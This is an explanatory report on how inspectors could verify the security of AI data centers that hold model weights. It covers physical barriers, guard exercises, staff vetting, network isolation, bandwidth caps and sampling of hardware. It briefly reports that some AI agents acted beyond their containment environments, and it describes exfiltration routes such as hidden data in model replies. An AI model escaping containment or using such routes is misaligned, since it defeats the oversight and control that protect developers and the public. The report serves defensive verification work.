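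**Shielding** against electromagnetic leakage, known as TEMPEST protection, is needed because computers give off faint signals. An attacker with good equipment may be able to recover information from them. The SL5 draft requires shielding around the whole Red Zone, filtered power and no wireless devices. It also requires shielded cabinets for the machines that process the most sensitive models. These cabinets must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power, across a wide range of frequencies. Inspectors can't check this by eye, but a specialist can measure it with a transmitter on one side of the shielding and a receiver on the other. A badly fitted door or a new cable can invalidate the result. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether the cabinets need the full 100 decibels, so for now an inspector might measure the shielding accurately and still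 not know whether the facility had passed.

**Visitor and badge records** list who signed in or used a badge to enter the building. To test them, inspectors can compare the log with the number of people on the door camera's footage for a randomly chosen hour. This reveals shared badges and people who followed others in, but not false identities. In 2005 the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that 16 foreign construction workers had repeatedly entered Y-12 with false documents. Badge records also don't show what people carried. A 2008 review of Y-12 found that staff might have improperly brought as many as 37 laptops into a restricted area, besides the one that prompted the review.

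Guards are easy to count but hard to assess. Inspectors can compare the duty roster with the people at their posts, read the written orders, and ask guards how they would respond to a particular alarm. They should also try out the equipment. At Y-12, contractors installed 90 concrete barriers with gun ports too small for the sights on the guards' weapons. Counting the barriers, guards and rifles would not have revealed the problem. A 2007 report found that half of the dog teams observed at selected Energy Department sites had failed the explosives test. If a data center relies on the police for its armed response, inspectors need to time the police as well as the guards.

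Most checks of barriers, alarms and guards can reveal defects within a day or two. The most important results are how long each barrier holds and how quickly guards arrive. Inspectors can time the guards on site, but they would have to destroy a door to measure how long it survives an attack, so they would normally take that figure from a laboratory.

### Why SCIF construction needs watching

Wallboard covers much of what makes a finished SCIF secure. The slides from SAME describe steel or wood frames running from the true floor to the true ceiling, with plywood or steel mesh to slow an intruder, and insulation and several layers of wallboard to block sound. An inspector can't tell from the painted surface whether the mesh is there. The government's accrediting official therefore approves the design, oversees the construction, and accredits the space only after reviewing checklists and floor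 plans. Staff can set up classified networks only after accreditation.

Soviet workers began building a new American embassy in Moscow in 1979 under an agreement between the two governments. They made concrete parts away from the site, where Americans could not watch them. American investigators later found listening devices built into the structure, and the United States halted the work in 1985. Because the devices were inside structural concrete, nobody could remove them all without taking much of the building apart. After years of argument about whether to demolish it, the United States replaced the top floors using American workers and materials, and the building opened in 2000. The investigators had possession of the building and years to search it, but their government still chose to rebuild the top floors rather than trust that they had found everything.

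An international body would usually arrive too late to watch the construction, because it would get involved when a developer applied to train a model, and by then the data center might have been running for years. Inspectors could ask for photographs and delivery records from the construction, and they could open the walls at points they chose. Opening walls works well for finding widespread shortcuts. If builders had left the mesh out of a tenth of the panels, opening 20 at random would give an 88 percent chance of finding at least one bad panel. But if a single device were planted in one of 1,000 panels, opening 20 would give only a 2 percent chance of finding it.

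New data centers offer a better opportunity, because a developer that wants SL5 could invite inspectors before it builds. The body would need some assurance that it would accept the result later, and the developer would have to admit outsiders before knowing which model it would train there.

### Mock attacks at nuclear sites

A force-on-force exercise tests detection, delay and response together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used such exercises to inspect power plants since 1991. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how they worked in 2025. Inspectors first tour the site, study the guards' positions and numbers, and use a model of the plant to play through attacks. They then write attack scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with advice from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. A mock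 attacking team carries out the scenarios, using electronic equipment to simulate weapons and explosives. A second force defends against the mock attack while the plant's usual guards stay on duty.

The attackers have the abilities set out in the design-basis threat, an official description of the attackers a site must be able to defend against, including their equipment and tactics. At a power plant, they try to reach and "destroy" a target set, the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or spent fuel. At two fuel facilities that handle highly enriched uranium, guards also have to prevent theft, so these facilities are the closer precedent for protecting weights.

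| Result | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the approved protective strategy | 30 |
| Marginal | The guards saved part of the target set, but the attackers reached some of it first | 1 |
| Ineffective | The guards did not show that they could carry out the strategy | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something abnormal in the exercise skewed the result | 0 |

Bad weather canceled two more exercises and a lapse in government funding canceled one. Two ineffective exercises out of 33 is a failure rate of 6 percent. From 2018 to 2025 the NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises, with no more than two in any year. It rated all eight as findings of very low security significance, which required no further action once the plant had corrected the fault. The ratings alone do not show that some of these exercises were mock battles the guards lost.

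In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) reports that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and that mock attackers reached their goal at 27 of those 57, even though the owners had strengthened security before the tests. Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and has long criticized the NRC, agrees that performance has improved significantly since then, and puts current failures at about 5 to 10 percent of plants a year. The plants that failed in the 1990s had guards, fences and federal oversight, all of which an inspector could have confirmed with a checklist.

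An exercise would in one respect be harder to pass at a data center than at a reactor, because a thief needs only one complete copy of the weights. Attackers at a reactor have to destroy everything in a target set, so guards can lose part of it and still prevent a disaster. An exercise tests only the attack in its scenario, so it would show little about a bribed technician. An international body would also first have to write a design-basis threat for weights, which means agreeing on how many attackers to assume and what they can do.

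#### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

A US executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to streamline its work, and from June 2025 it inspected only the minimum number of items its security procedures require. In February 2026, NRC staff proposed a wider overhaul in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*. They estimated that it would cut yearly security inspection from 287 hours per plant to between 149 and 170. Cybersecurity inspections would happen every three years instead of every two, even though they produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. The staff said that plants had become better at complying.

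The staff wanted two NRC exercises per visit, because a single exercise may end quickly or test only one narrow line of attack. In April the commissioners approved most of the overhaul but kept the number at one, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). They also gave plant owners a larger role in writing the scenarios. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the owners will run the exercise and the NRC will observe it.

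The commissioners also approved a staff proposal to stop labeling exercises "effective" or "ineffective" and to stop treating a lost exercise as a violation in itself. The staff argued that simulations and pauses can distort an exercise, and that the labels encouraged a win-or-lose attitude and disputes over planning. They also noted that the annual report to Congress would have to change, because nobody would formally judge the outcome. The yearly count of ineffective exercises may therefore end with 2025.

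Jeremy Groom, acting director of the NRC's reactor office, defended the changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said that plant staff know their own buildings, so their help will make the scenarios more realistic, and that the NRC will still choose the target. Lyman considers the move to owner-run exercises legally dubious. A 2005 law requires the NRC to conduct security evaluations that include such exercises at least every three years, and to limit conflicts of interest that could affect the results. Lyman also points out that the staff had not offered the commissioners this option. When the industry proposed something similar around 2000, the former Navy SEAL who then led the NRC's tests called it "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping".

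No results from owner-run inspections exist yet, so the dispute depends on incentives. Groom is probably right that insiders can write a more realistic attack, but they also have the most to lose if it succeeds. The NRC staff acknowledged that owners might seem less accountable for fixing problems and that the quality of their scenarios could vary.

The Energy Department, which oversees weapons sites such as Y-12, limits the difficulty of its exercises by scoring each scenario on the abilities it gives the attackers and setting a maximum total. NRC staff plan to evaluate a version of this scoring matrix that the nuclear industry is developing. They say it would keep scenarios challenging but reasonable for a private guard force, though people might conclude that the exercises no longer test the full threat. The staff also plan to stop simulating some tactics that are hard to act out fairly,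 including entry through unattended openings, the narrow gaps where a passage crosses a security boundary. Other inspections would have to cover those tactics. A pass would mean that the guards could defeat attacks up to the limit.

An international body would probably face the same choice between running exercises and observing them. Few states would welcome a foreign team rehearsing an armed raid on one of their most valuable buildings, so inspectors would more likely observe an exercise that the host runs. They could still insist on choosing the target and starting point, and on recording a plain result. They would also need to keep the scenario secret until the exercise began, since guards at Y-12 apparently saw the scenarios before a 2003 test.

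### Vetting the staff

Fences and guards do little to stop an employee who has permission to enter. Thiergart and colleagues propose five sensitivity levels for jobs, based on how much access each job gives to critical models and systems. Everyone would complete a disclosure form modeled on the one American officials fill in for a security clearance. For the top two levels, the company would also interview employees and people who know them. It would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the middle level would have to accept limits on second jobs and report foreign contacts, and those above them would also have to give notice of travel.

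Inspectors can check much of this from records. They can pick names at random from the door log, ask for each person's vetting file, and see whether the interviews took place and the screening is up to date. They can also confirm that people who left the company lost their access the same day. The door log is a better source of names than the personnel list because it also includes people who should not have had a badge.

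However, training records can be false. In 2005 the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that guards at the Oak Ridge site, which includes Y-12, had signed attendance sheets for training they never received. Managers had reported the planned hours of training as the actual hours, and guards spent about 40 percent less time on combat refresher training than the plan required. An inspector can check the records simply by asking a few guards, separately, what they did in last month's training.

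Even accurate screening records are weak evidence of employees' loyalty. Suppose 500 people have access to the weights and one of them works for a foreign intelligence service. A screening process that flagged 80 percent of spies and 5 percent of honest people would flag about 25 honest employees and have a one-in-five chance of missing the spy. Inspectors could confirm that the company had carried out every step for all 500 people and still not know whether there was a spy or who it was.

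Private companies also have fewer means of screening and monitoring staff than governments do. Thiergart and colleagues note that laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely a company can monitor its staff, and they have not settled how to screen foreign citizens to an equal standard. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers wider access to the US government's vetting programs. That would probably improve the screening, but international inspectors would find it harder to check, because the evidence would be in government files that a state is unlikely to show them. It would also offer no protection if the state doing the vetting wanted the weights itself.

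Rules that limit what one person can do are easier to inspect than loyalty. The SL5 draft requires two authorized people to be in a Red Zone at all times, and a second person's approval for critical operations on the weights. Inspectors can ask an authorized employee to try to enter alone, or to start such an operation without a colleague's approval. If both attempts fail, a disloyal employee would need an accomplice or an inattentive colleague.

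## Network isolation

A thief can copy weights over a network connection without getting past a guard, so developers try to isolate the computers that hold the weights. In a security plan, "isolated" could mean any of four arrangements, which differ in how well they protect the weights and how much of that protection inspectors can check.

### Four kinds of isolation

An air-gapped system has no wired or wireless connection to outside networks, so data can move between them only on a storage device that somebody carries.

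A data diode is a link that carries data in only one direction. In a typical optical design, the sending end has a light source but no sensor, and the receiving end has only a sensor, so nothing can travel back along the fiber. A diode that points inward lets a developer bring in training data and software without letting anything out through the link, even a message confirming that the data arrived. A diode that points outward stops attackers from sending commands in through the link, but it doesn't stop the weights from leaving.

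A hardware bandwidth cap limits how much data can leave per second. Data can flow both ways, but outbound transfer is so slow that copying the weights would take months or years. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing language model output, explains that limiting outbound data is appealing because if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever the method of attack.

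A system separated by software settings is still cabled to other networks, but staff have configured a firewall or switch to refuse certain traffic. This is cheap and flexible, but anyone who gains control of the device can undo it. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, told NIST that a "virtual" air gap is not an air gap, and that many so-called air gaps aren't real.

The table shows how inspectors could check each arrangement. Firmware is the built-in software that runs a device such as a network switch.

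| Arrangement | What inspectors can trace by eye | What needs a test | What depends on firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Cables that cross the boundary; visible antennas | Whether anything is transmitting by radio | Whether wireless parts left in the equipment are really off |
| Data diode | The direction of the link; any second cable that bypasses it | Whether data sent the wrong way arrives | Little in a purely optical diode; more if electronics enforce the direction |
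| Hardware cap | The number of outbound links, and whether each passes through the limiting device | How long a large file takes to leave | The limit itself, unless the component physically can't go faster |
| Software settings | Very little, since the cables look the same whatever the rules | Whether forbidden connections fail | Nearly everything |

### The network rules in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues place one isolated network inside another. The outer one, which they call the SL5 Network, has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Researchers work there, and AI models can run experiments in confined environments within it. It contains weight enclaves, the isolated parts of the network in which systems may read the weights directly. Training, fine-tuning and running the protected models happen in an enclave. Only software that staff have tested and cryptographically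 signed may run there, so researchers can't write new code and run it immediately.

By the definitions above, only the outer network is air-gapped. Each enclave has a capped link to it so that code and requests can enter and answers can leave, although the draft describes the enclaves as air-gapped too.

All of the outer network's equipment must be in Red Zones, but these may be at several sites, including remote offices. A cable leaving the data center may therefore be allowed, but inspectors have to find out where it goes and examine the other end. If somebody in a remote office connected a computer on this network to the internet, the data center would lose its air gap even though nothing inside it had changed.

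All traffic between sites must pass through two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose it. Inspectors can read the makers' names on the devices and look up whether the models have passed the required American laboratory validation. Any cable that carries enclave traffic out of a Red Zone must run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted. Inspectors can follow the conduit on foot and ask staff to trigger its alarm.

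Each enclave must be in a single building, and no network may directly connect two enclaves. Any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. According to Mondaq's commentary on the NIST draft, such training uses computing resources efficiently but relies on public high-speed networks whose traffic attackers can intercept. If a developer's plan described training over a fast link between two data centers, the international body could tell without an inspection that the plan conflicted with the SL5 draft.

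The draft doesn't yet specify how low the cap should be, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Inspectors could measure a cap precisely but would have no figure to compare it with unless the developer's approved plan included one.

A cap also does little to protect secrets that are much smaller than the weights. A few pages of text can describe a new training method, and a link useful for research will carry that much in seconds. According to RAND's study of algorithmic insights, protecting them from highly capable states could also require isolated facilities. A developer protecting its methods as well as its weights would need to rely more on the air gap around the outer network.

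### How long it takes to copy a model

The time needed to send the weights out over a network depends on their size and the speed of the link:

time = size of the file in bits ÷ bits that can leave per second

Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes 2 bytes to store. The file is then 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A link of 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary in a data center, would carry it in about 27 minutes. At 1 megabit a second, it would take about 185 days.

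| Outbound speed | Full file (2 terabytes) | Compressed 16 times (125 gigabytes) | Compressed 100 times (20 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 100 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 12 days | 44 hours |
| 10 kilobits a second | 51 years | 3 years | 185 days |

These figures assume that the thief uses the whole link at full speed day and night. A real thief would probably be slower, because he would have to share the link with ordinary traffic and avoid attention. The figures also assume only one outbound link. With ten links, each capped at 1 megabit a second, a thief could send out the full file in less than 19 days.

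Compression makes the biggest difference. Companies that compress models for everyday use need them to run efficiently, which in practice has limited them to shrinking models to about a quarter of their original size. A thief can compress a model further and repair the damage later by retraining. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, using a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compressed it to about a sixteenth of its original size, then retrained it on roughly 0.01 percent as much data as its makers had used. Its accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell by 1.6 percent.

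The evidence for higher compression ratios is weaker. Brown and colleagues measured how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, and inferred that 160-fold compression might be possible. This measurement doesn't show that the recovered model works well. Both models are much smaller than the one in the example, though larger models seemed easier to compress. A cautious inspector would ask whether the cap still gives enough time if the file shrinks by a factor of 100.

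Brown and colleagues also provide a way to estimate how much a delay helps the defender. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed after *T* days is (1 − *p*) to the power *T*. If nobody is monitoring, *p* is zero and the thief succeeds however long the theft takes. With a 1 percent daily chance of detection, a thief who needed 185 days would succeed about 16 percent of the time. If he compressed the file to a sixteenth of its size and needed only 12 days, he would succeed about 89 percent of the time.

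A limit on the total data that leaves the facility doesn't depend on detection in this way. If the smallest usable copy of the weights is 20 gigabytes and only 10 gigabytes ever leave, a thief can't get a complete copy. But a link running at 1 megabit a second sends 10 gigabytes in less than a day, so the developer would have to keep renewing the allowance. Each renewal would let the thief take another 10 gigabytes unless somebody had checked the contents of the last batch.

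#### Whether a developer could work under a cap

A link of 1 megabit a second can carry about 20,000 words of plain English text every second, and a link of 10 kilobits a second can carry about 200. The faster link could serve a few hundred researchers reading a model's answers, but not a company's public customers. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from MIRI, an American nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates that a large group of servers answering customers needs several gigabits a second. At 5 gigabits a second, the full 2 terabytes could leave in 53 minutes.

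Thiergart and colleagues base their cap on the assumption that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and say that a developer otherwise needs other controls. They suggest ways to reduce the outputs, such as sending out the model's conclusions without its intermediate reasoning. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a more drastic reduction, where a weaker model outside writes the full text and the most capable model only answers its short questions. Ordinary language also compresses better than weights do, so a developer can compress the legitimate traffic and then lower the cap.

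*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that at least one developer, Anthropic, already limits outbound data. The paper also recommends that servers running a model send messages only in reply to incoming requests. This would block a program that sends data on its own, but not an attacker who sends requests and has pieces of the weights hidden in the replies. Brown and colleagues assume the second kind of attacker. A cap on outbound data helps in both cases, because hidden data also uses bandwidth.

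A cap on outbound data also applies whether the sender is a hacker, an employee or the model. In 2026 OpenAI found that some of its AI agents had acted beyond the environments meant to contain them.

These figures don't apply to someone who can carry the weights out of the building, since a single storage drive can hold the whole file.

### RAND's design for running a finished model

Most data centers are general-purpose facilities, which gives inspectors a lot to check. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes building facilities that do only inference, which means running a trained model to get answers from it. The design, which aims at SL5, divides the facility into strictly separated parts, uses data diodes to keep traffic one-way, and has engineers prove mathematically that the rules for communication between the parts work as specified.

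The security measures make the facility considerably less convenient to use, because they limit connectivity, fix the software and allow few people to enter. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. RAND says proven technologies are enough to build one now, but it recommends detailed design and a prototype as the next steps.

In their slides *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Steve Comer of RAND and the security consultant William Young make similar choices for an AI data center that faces a state attacker. They call for no networking, fixed software, restricted physical inputs and minimal staff on site. The system would work intermittently and tolerate delays. They argue that adding controls to a general-purpose facility has limited potential.

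This approach would help inspectors as much as the developer. If the software never changes, inspectors can compare its digital fingerprint with that of the approved version and quickly see whether anyone has altered it. If the plan allows three connections, a fourth is a violation whatever its purpose. The path by which answers leave would be harder to inspect. An outbound diode doesn't limit how much data passes through it, so inspectors would need to examine the mechanism that distinguishes answers from pieces of the weights.

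RAND's design covers running a trained model. Training is harder to isolate because researchers keep changing the code, bringing in large amounts of data and saving copies of the unfinished weights. A developer could train a model elsewhere and then move it to a secure inference data center, but a thief could instead copy the weights from the less protected training site. An international body that approved training runs would therefore still have to inspect that site.

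### Following the cables

Inspectors should begin with the host's network drawings, which are supposed to show the network's boundary. Most of the thousands of cables in a large training hall connect machines inside that boundary, and inspectors can ignore these at first. They need to count the links that cross the boundary and compare them with the drawings. If a link in the drawings is missing from the hall, the drawings may only be out of date, but a link that isn't in the drawings means that the security plan didn't consider every way out of the network.

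When a cable goes through a wall, inspectors should follow it to its other end, or have staff unplug it and see which connection goes dead. They should also look at unused fiber that builders left for later expansion, because connecting it after the visit would take staff only a few minutes. An operator may reasonably refuse to unplug a live cable during a training run, and inspectors then have to rely on labels and records for that link.

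A training cluster usually has several networks. One connects the AI chips to each other, another connects them to storage, and others serve users and administrators. The Foundation for American Innovation studied common security standards to find where their assumptions about network structure, and about where to enforce security, don't hold in AI data centers. An inspector using a checklist written for an ordinary company might examine the main internet connection thoroughly and miss the other networks.

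Inspectors should pay particular attention to the management network, which administrators use to restart machines, reinstall their software and check for faults, often even when a machine's main system is off. It can therefore reach nearly every server, although its cables are slower and may run to separate switches in another room. Inspectors should ask whether equipment suppliers can log in from outside to provide support, and then look for the connection that would allow it.

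Cooling, power and fire-suppression systems have networks too, and maintenance contractors may monitor them remotely. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to isolate these systems when several Red Zones share them. Inspectors can still check whether any cable or radio link connects a cooling controller to the machines that hold the weights, and whether that controller also connects to the internet. If both are true, the facility doesn't have an air gap, even if the drawings show one.

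The SL5 draft requires staff to hardwire all equipment in Red Zones and to physically remove or disable its wireless parts. Removal is easier to verify, because inspectors can open a device and see that the part is gone. If staff have only switched it off, inspectors have to trust the setting and the firmware that enforces it. A radio receiver can detect only devices that transmit during the visit.

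#### Signals that don't use the network

An air gap stops network traffic, but power cables, metal pipes and cooling water can carry signals out of a room. This matters mainly if an attacker can plant hardware inside the facility, or if the host wants to deceive the inspectors. MIRI's study considers such a host, which agrees to monitoring but will exploit any gap it can use without much risk of getting caught.

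The study recommends accepting a leak of a few kilobits a second, because stopping every possible signal would cost far more. At 5 kilobits a second, the 2-terabyte file in the earlier example would take about 101 years to leak out, or about one year if the thief compressed it by a factor of 100. The study estimates that suitable enclosures, filters and sensors would cost less than 1 percent of the price of the computers they protect. The study is based on three weeks of research, and it says the parties to an agreement would probably want to build a prototype and attack it before trusting the design.

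Inspectors could look for unexplained equipment, measure whether an enclosure blocks radio signals, open servers, or take servers apart. They would learn more at each step but also interrupt more of the facility's work. They could take a quick look at most of a data center but could open only a sample of its servers.

### Testing the links

To test a data diode, inspectors can ask staff to send harmless data the wrong way and confirm that none arrives. They also need to look for a return path, since an ordinary cable beside the diode would let data bypass it. A purely optical diode is probably the easiest barrier to trust, because inspectors can see that one end has no transmitter.

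To verify a cap on outbound bandwidth, inspectors need to time a transfer. At 1 megabit a second, a 100-megabyte test file should take about 13 minutes to leave. Inspectors should also send several files at once, because some devices limit each connection rather than the whole link, and repeat the test on every outbound link. If the limit comes from a component that physically can't go faster, the result will probably still hold a month later unless somebody replaces the component, whereas an administrator could change a limit that comes from a setting in seconds.

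The SL5 draft requires developers to run tests of this kind, called exfiltration tests, but lets each developer decide how often. Inspectors could ask for the date and result of the last test and then choose a link on which to repeat it.

A host might accept these tests more readily than a search of its computers, because inspectors don't need to see the weights or the code. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, make this point about a related use of bandwidth limits. They propose giving groups of chips, for example 128 per group, only slow external links, so that each group can still run a model but can't efficiently join a large training run elsewhere. They think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing technology, and that inspectors could verify it with only physical access and monitoring.

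Separation by software settings takes more work to check. Inspectors can have an administrator display a firewall's current rules. They can then compare these with the approved rules and try connections that should fail. A firewall may have thousands of rules, and inspectors would have time to try only a few of the connections they forbid. The log of past changes is often more informative than the current rules. It might show that staff opened a connection for maintenance and left it open for three weeks.

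Traffic logs can also help inspectors find unexplained outbound data. If a weight enclave sent out 3 gigabytes a day last month and its users' work accounts for only 1, the operator should be able to explain the other 2. But an attacker who controls the device that writes the logs can falsify them. Network monitors installed by the inspectors would give better evidence, but using them would take more than a single visit.

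#### Trusting the firmware

A device's display shows what its firmware reports, so if someone has altered the firmware, the display may show the approved settings while the device does something else. Thiergart and colleagues say that firmware carries out all the other security mechanisms in an AI chip, so an attacker who can change it can switch them off.

The draft would require AI chips to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer and to prove cryptographically which version they are running. This proof would let inspectors check a chip without trusting the server around it, though they would still have to trust the manufacturer. Current chips don't meet these requirements. For example, some of the protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor, and chipmakers' security claims don't cover physical attacks.

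These firmware rules apply to AI chips. For other components, the draft leaves startup checks to existing government standards and the developer's own policies. Those components include the device that enforces the bandwidth cap, which may be the most important one for keeping the weights inside the facility. Inspectors would therefore want to know the model and firmware version of each such device, and which laboratory tested it.

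### The theft of the CIA's hacking tools

On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history and concluded that an employee had stolen the data in spring 2016. The employee later gave the data to WikiLeaks, according to Roll Call's *CIA suffered historic data loss from lax cybersecurity, report says* (2020).

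The public learned of the task force's findings in June 2020. Senator Ron Wyden had obtained a redacted excerpt from the Justice Department after the excerpt was used as evidence in a court case, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

The tools were on DevLAN, a network that the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence used to develop software. The task force grouped DevLAN with the agency's "mission systems", which individual units ran outside the control of the central computing staff. It said these systems were not connected to the main enterprise network, though the released text does not say that DevLAN had an air gap. DevLAN had been through certification and accreditation and met every agency requirement at the time.

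But nobody monitored what users did on the network. The servers didn't keep adequate records of activity, and there were no effective controls on removable storage. Users shared administrator passwords and could read old data indefinitely. The center hadn't divided most of its sensitive tools into compartments that would have limited each person's access. The task force also found that no single officer had the power to make sure the agency's systems were secure and stayed that way.

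As a result, the CIA could not work out how much it had lost. The task force's estimate ran from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes. The lower figure is enough for a copy of the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example, compressed to a sixteenth of its size, and the upper figure is enough for 17 full copies. The agency didn't notice the theft for about a year, until WikiLeaks announced it. The task force wrote that if the employee had given the data to a foreign state instead, the CIA might still not have known.

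Size may have protected some of the files. The task force believed, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder with the final versions of the tools. WikiLeaks had published material from elsewhere on the network, even though the final versions were newer and easier to use. The folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to export. This somewhat supports the idea that large files are harder to steal. But the folder was about as large as the weights in the example, and the CIA could not rule out that the employee had taken far more.

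An inspector checking DevLAN's isolation in early 2016 might have found nothing wrong, because the certificate was genuine and the network complied with the rules. A better test would have been to pick a recent day and ask an administrator to show which users had copied files and how much. Staff could not have answered reliably, so the inspector would have known within minutes that a theft could go unnoticed. While users shared administrator passwords, even good logs would have shown only which account copied the files, not who was using it.

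## Hardware inventory and storage media

Network limits don't stop a thief from carrying out a drive that holds the weights, or reveal a device that someone altered before delivery. Inspectors therefore also need to check whether every device on the host's list is present, whether the building contains unlisted devices, and whether each device is genuine and unaltered.

### Missing, undeclared and altered devices

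*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketches a separate inspection for each of these problems, under a treaty that tracks AI chips. Baker offers the sketch to show what nuclear methods could achieve, not as a policy proposal. Much of the sketch also applies to other equipment.

To look for missing chips, inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the host's list and ask to see those chips. A host might say that a chip has just left for another site, so Baker suggests that facilities hold each chip for a minimum period before shipping it. Counting chips needs no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin at once if states let them in.

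The hardware inventory is little help in finding undeclared chips. Baker's inspectors count the chips in server rooms, look in rooms that supposedly contain none, and compare the building with its drawings to check for hidden rooms. Other inspectors watch the exits so that nobody can move equipment out of a room before it is searched. Searching for threats to the weights is harder because an undeclared device could be a small radio transmitter instead of a rack of chips.

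An altered chip can be in the right slot with the right serial number, so inspectors can detect it only by testing it. Baker would have inspectors check a random sample for tampering, but he doesn't specify how. He says affordable and secure methods of checking hardware are among the main things states would have to develop first.

| Question | Main method | What it fails to detect |
|---|---|---|
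| Is every declared device here? | Counting, and reading the serial numbers of a random sample | Alterations; weights copied from a device that is still there |
| Is any undeclared device here? | Searching rooms and racks, and comparing them with drawings | Very small devices, and parts hidden inside other equipment |
| Is each device genuine and unaltered? | Testing components and firmware | Any alteration that the test can't recognize |

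A missing storage drive may mean that someone has stolen weights, because a drive keeps its contents when the power is off. A missing accelerator, the type of chip that does most of the calculation in AI training, would rarely mean this, since its memory is lost without power. Its disappearance would still be serious under a treaty that limited computing power.

### How many devices to check

A large data center has too many devices for inspectors to test them all, so they have to take a sample. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with containers of uranium and plutonium. Suppose a site has *N* devices, of which *d* are altered, and inspectors will accept a probability *b* of missing every altered one. They then need to check about this many:

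checks = (1 − *b*^(1/*d*)) × (*N* − (*d* − 1)/2)

If inspectors check *n* of the *N* devices at random, they miss a given altered device with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, and all *d* altered devices with a probability of roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to *b* gives *n* = (1 − *b*^(1/*d*)) × *N*, the simpler version of the formula used by Lee, Kim and colleagues in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*. The term (*d* − 1)/2 in the full formula accounts for inspectors not checking the same device twice. The result is still a close approximation. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact calculation saves the IAEA at most three checks.

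For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered accelerator in a data center with 100,000 accelerators, *b* is 0.05. The last column of the table assumes that one inspector makes one check per minute, eight hours a day.

| Altered accelerators | Checks needed | Time for one inspector |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 300 | 5 hours |
| 25 | About 11,300 | 24 days |
| 1 | 95,000 | 198 days |

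An inspector can read a serial number in a minute. If each check meant removing an accelerator and testing it for an hour, one inspector would need nearly 38 working days to do even the 300 checks.

The number of checks needed depends mostly on the share of devices that are altered. If it is 1 percent, about 300 checks are enough whether the site has 10,000 devices or 100,000. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) makes the same point about audits in general. Checking a tenth of all items will catch at least one of 50 bad ones more than 99 percent of the time, but will catch a single bad one only 10 percent of the time. The paper counts an item as bad if its holder can't produce it, which is a sensible rule for inspectors too. Inspectors should also get the complete list of devices before they choose the sample, so that the host can't drop the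 selected devices from the list.

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because a bomb requires a minimum amount of material. If each container holds 1 kilogram of plutonium, someone who wants 8 kilograms has to take material from at least eight containers. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) explain in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* that the IAEA assumes a diverter will take material from whatever number of containers is hardest to detect, whether that means a lot from a few or a little from many. In one of their examples, which uses invented but realistic figures, inspectors make 137 measurements at an enrichment plant with 1,800 uranium cylinders. A diverter who splits the theft optimally between two types of cylinder has an 11 percent chance of being caught.

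How many devices an attacker must alter to steal the weights depends on which devices they are. An implant that could read only its own accelerator's memory would get just part of a large model. The 2-terabyte model in the earlier example would fill at least 25 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. But one altered storage server might handle the whole file. Random sampling is likely to catch a supplier who has delivered a thousand counterfeit parts, but it would probably miss one or two devices altered by an intelligence service. Inspectors should therefore check every critical device, such as the storage servers and the devices that cap outbound bandwidth. A facility may have only a handful of the latter.

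### Checks that miss altered devices

The sample sizes above assume that inspectors always recognize an altered device when they check it. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a study of how to find nuclear warheads on satellites, drops this assumption. If inspectors check a fraction *f* of all items and recognize each bad item they check with probability *κ*, the chance of missing all *d* bad items is about (1 − *κf*)^*d*.

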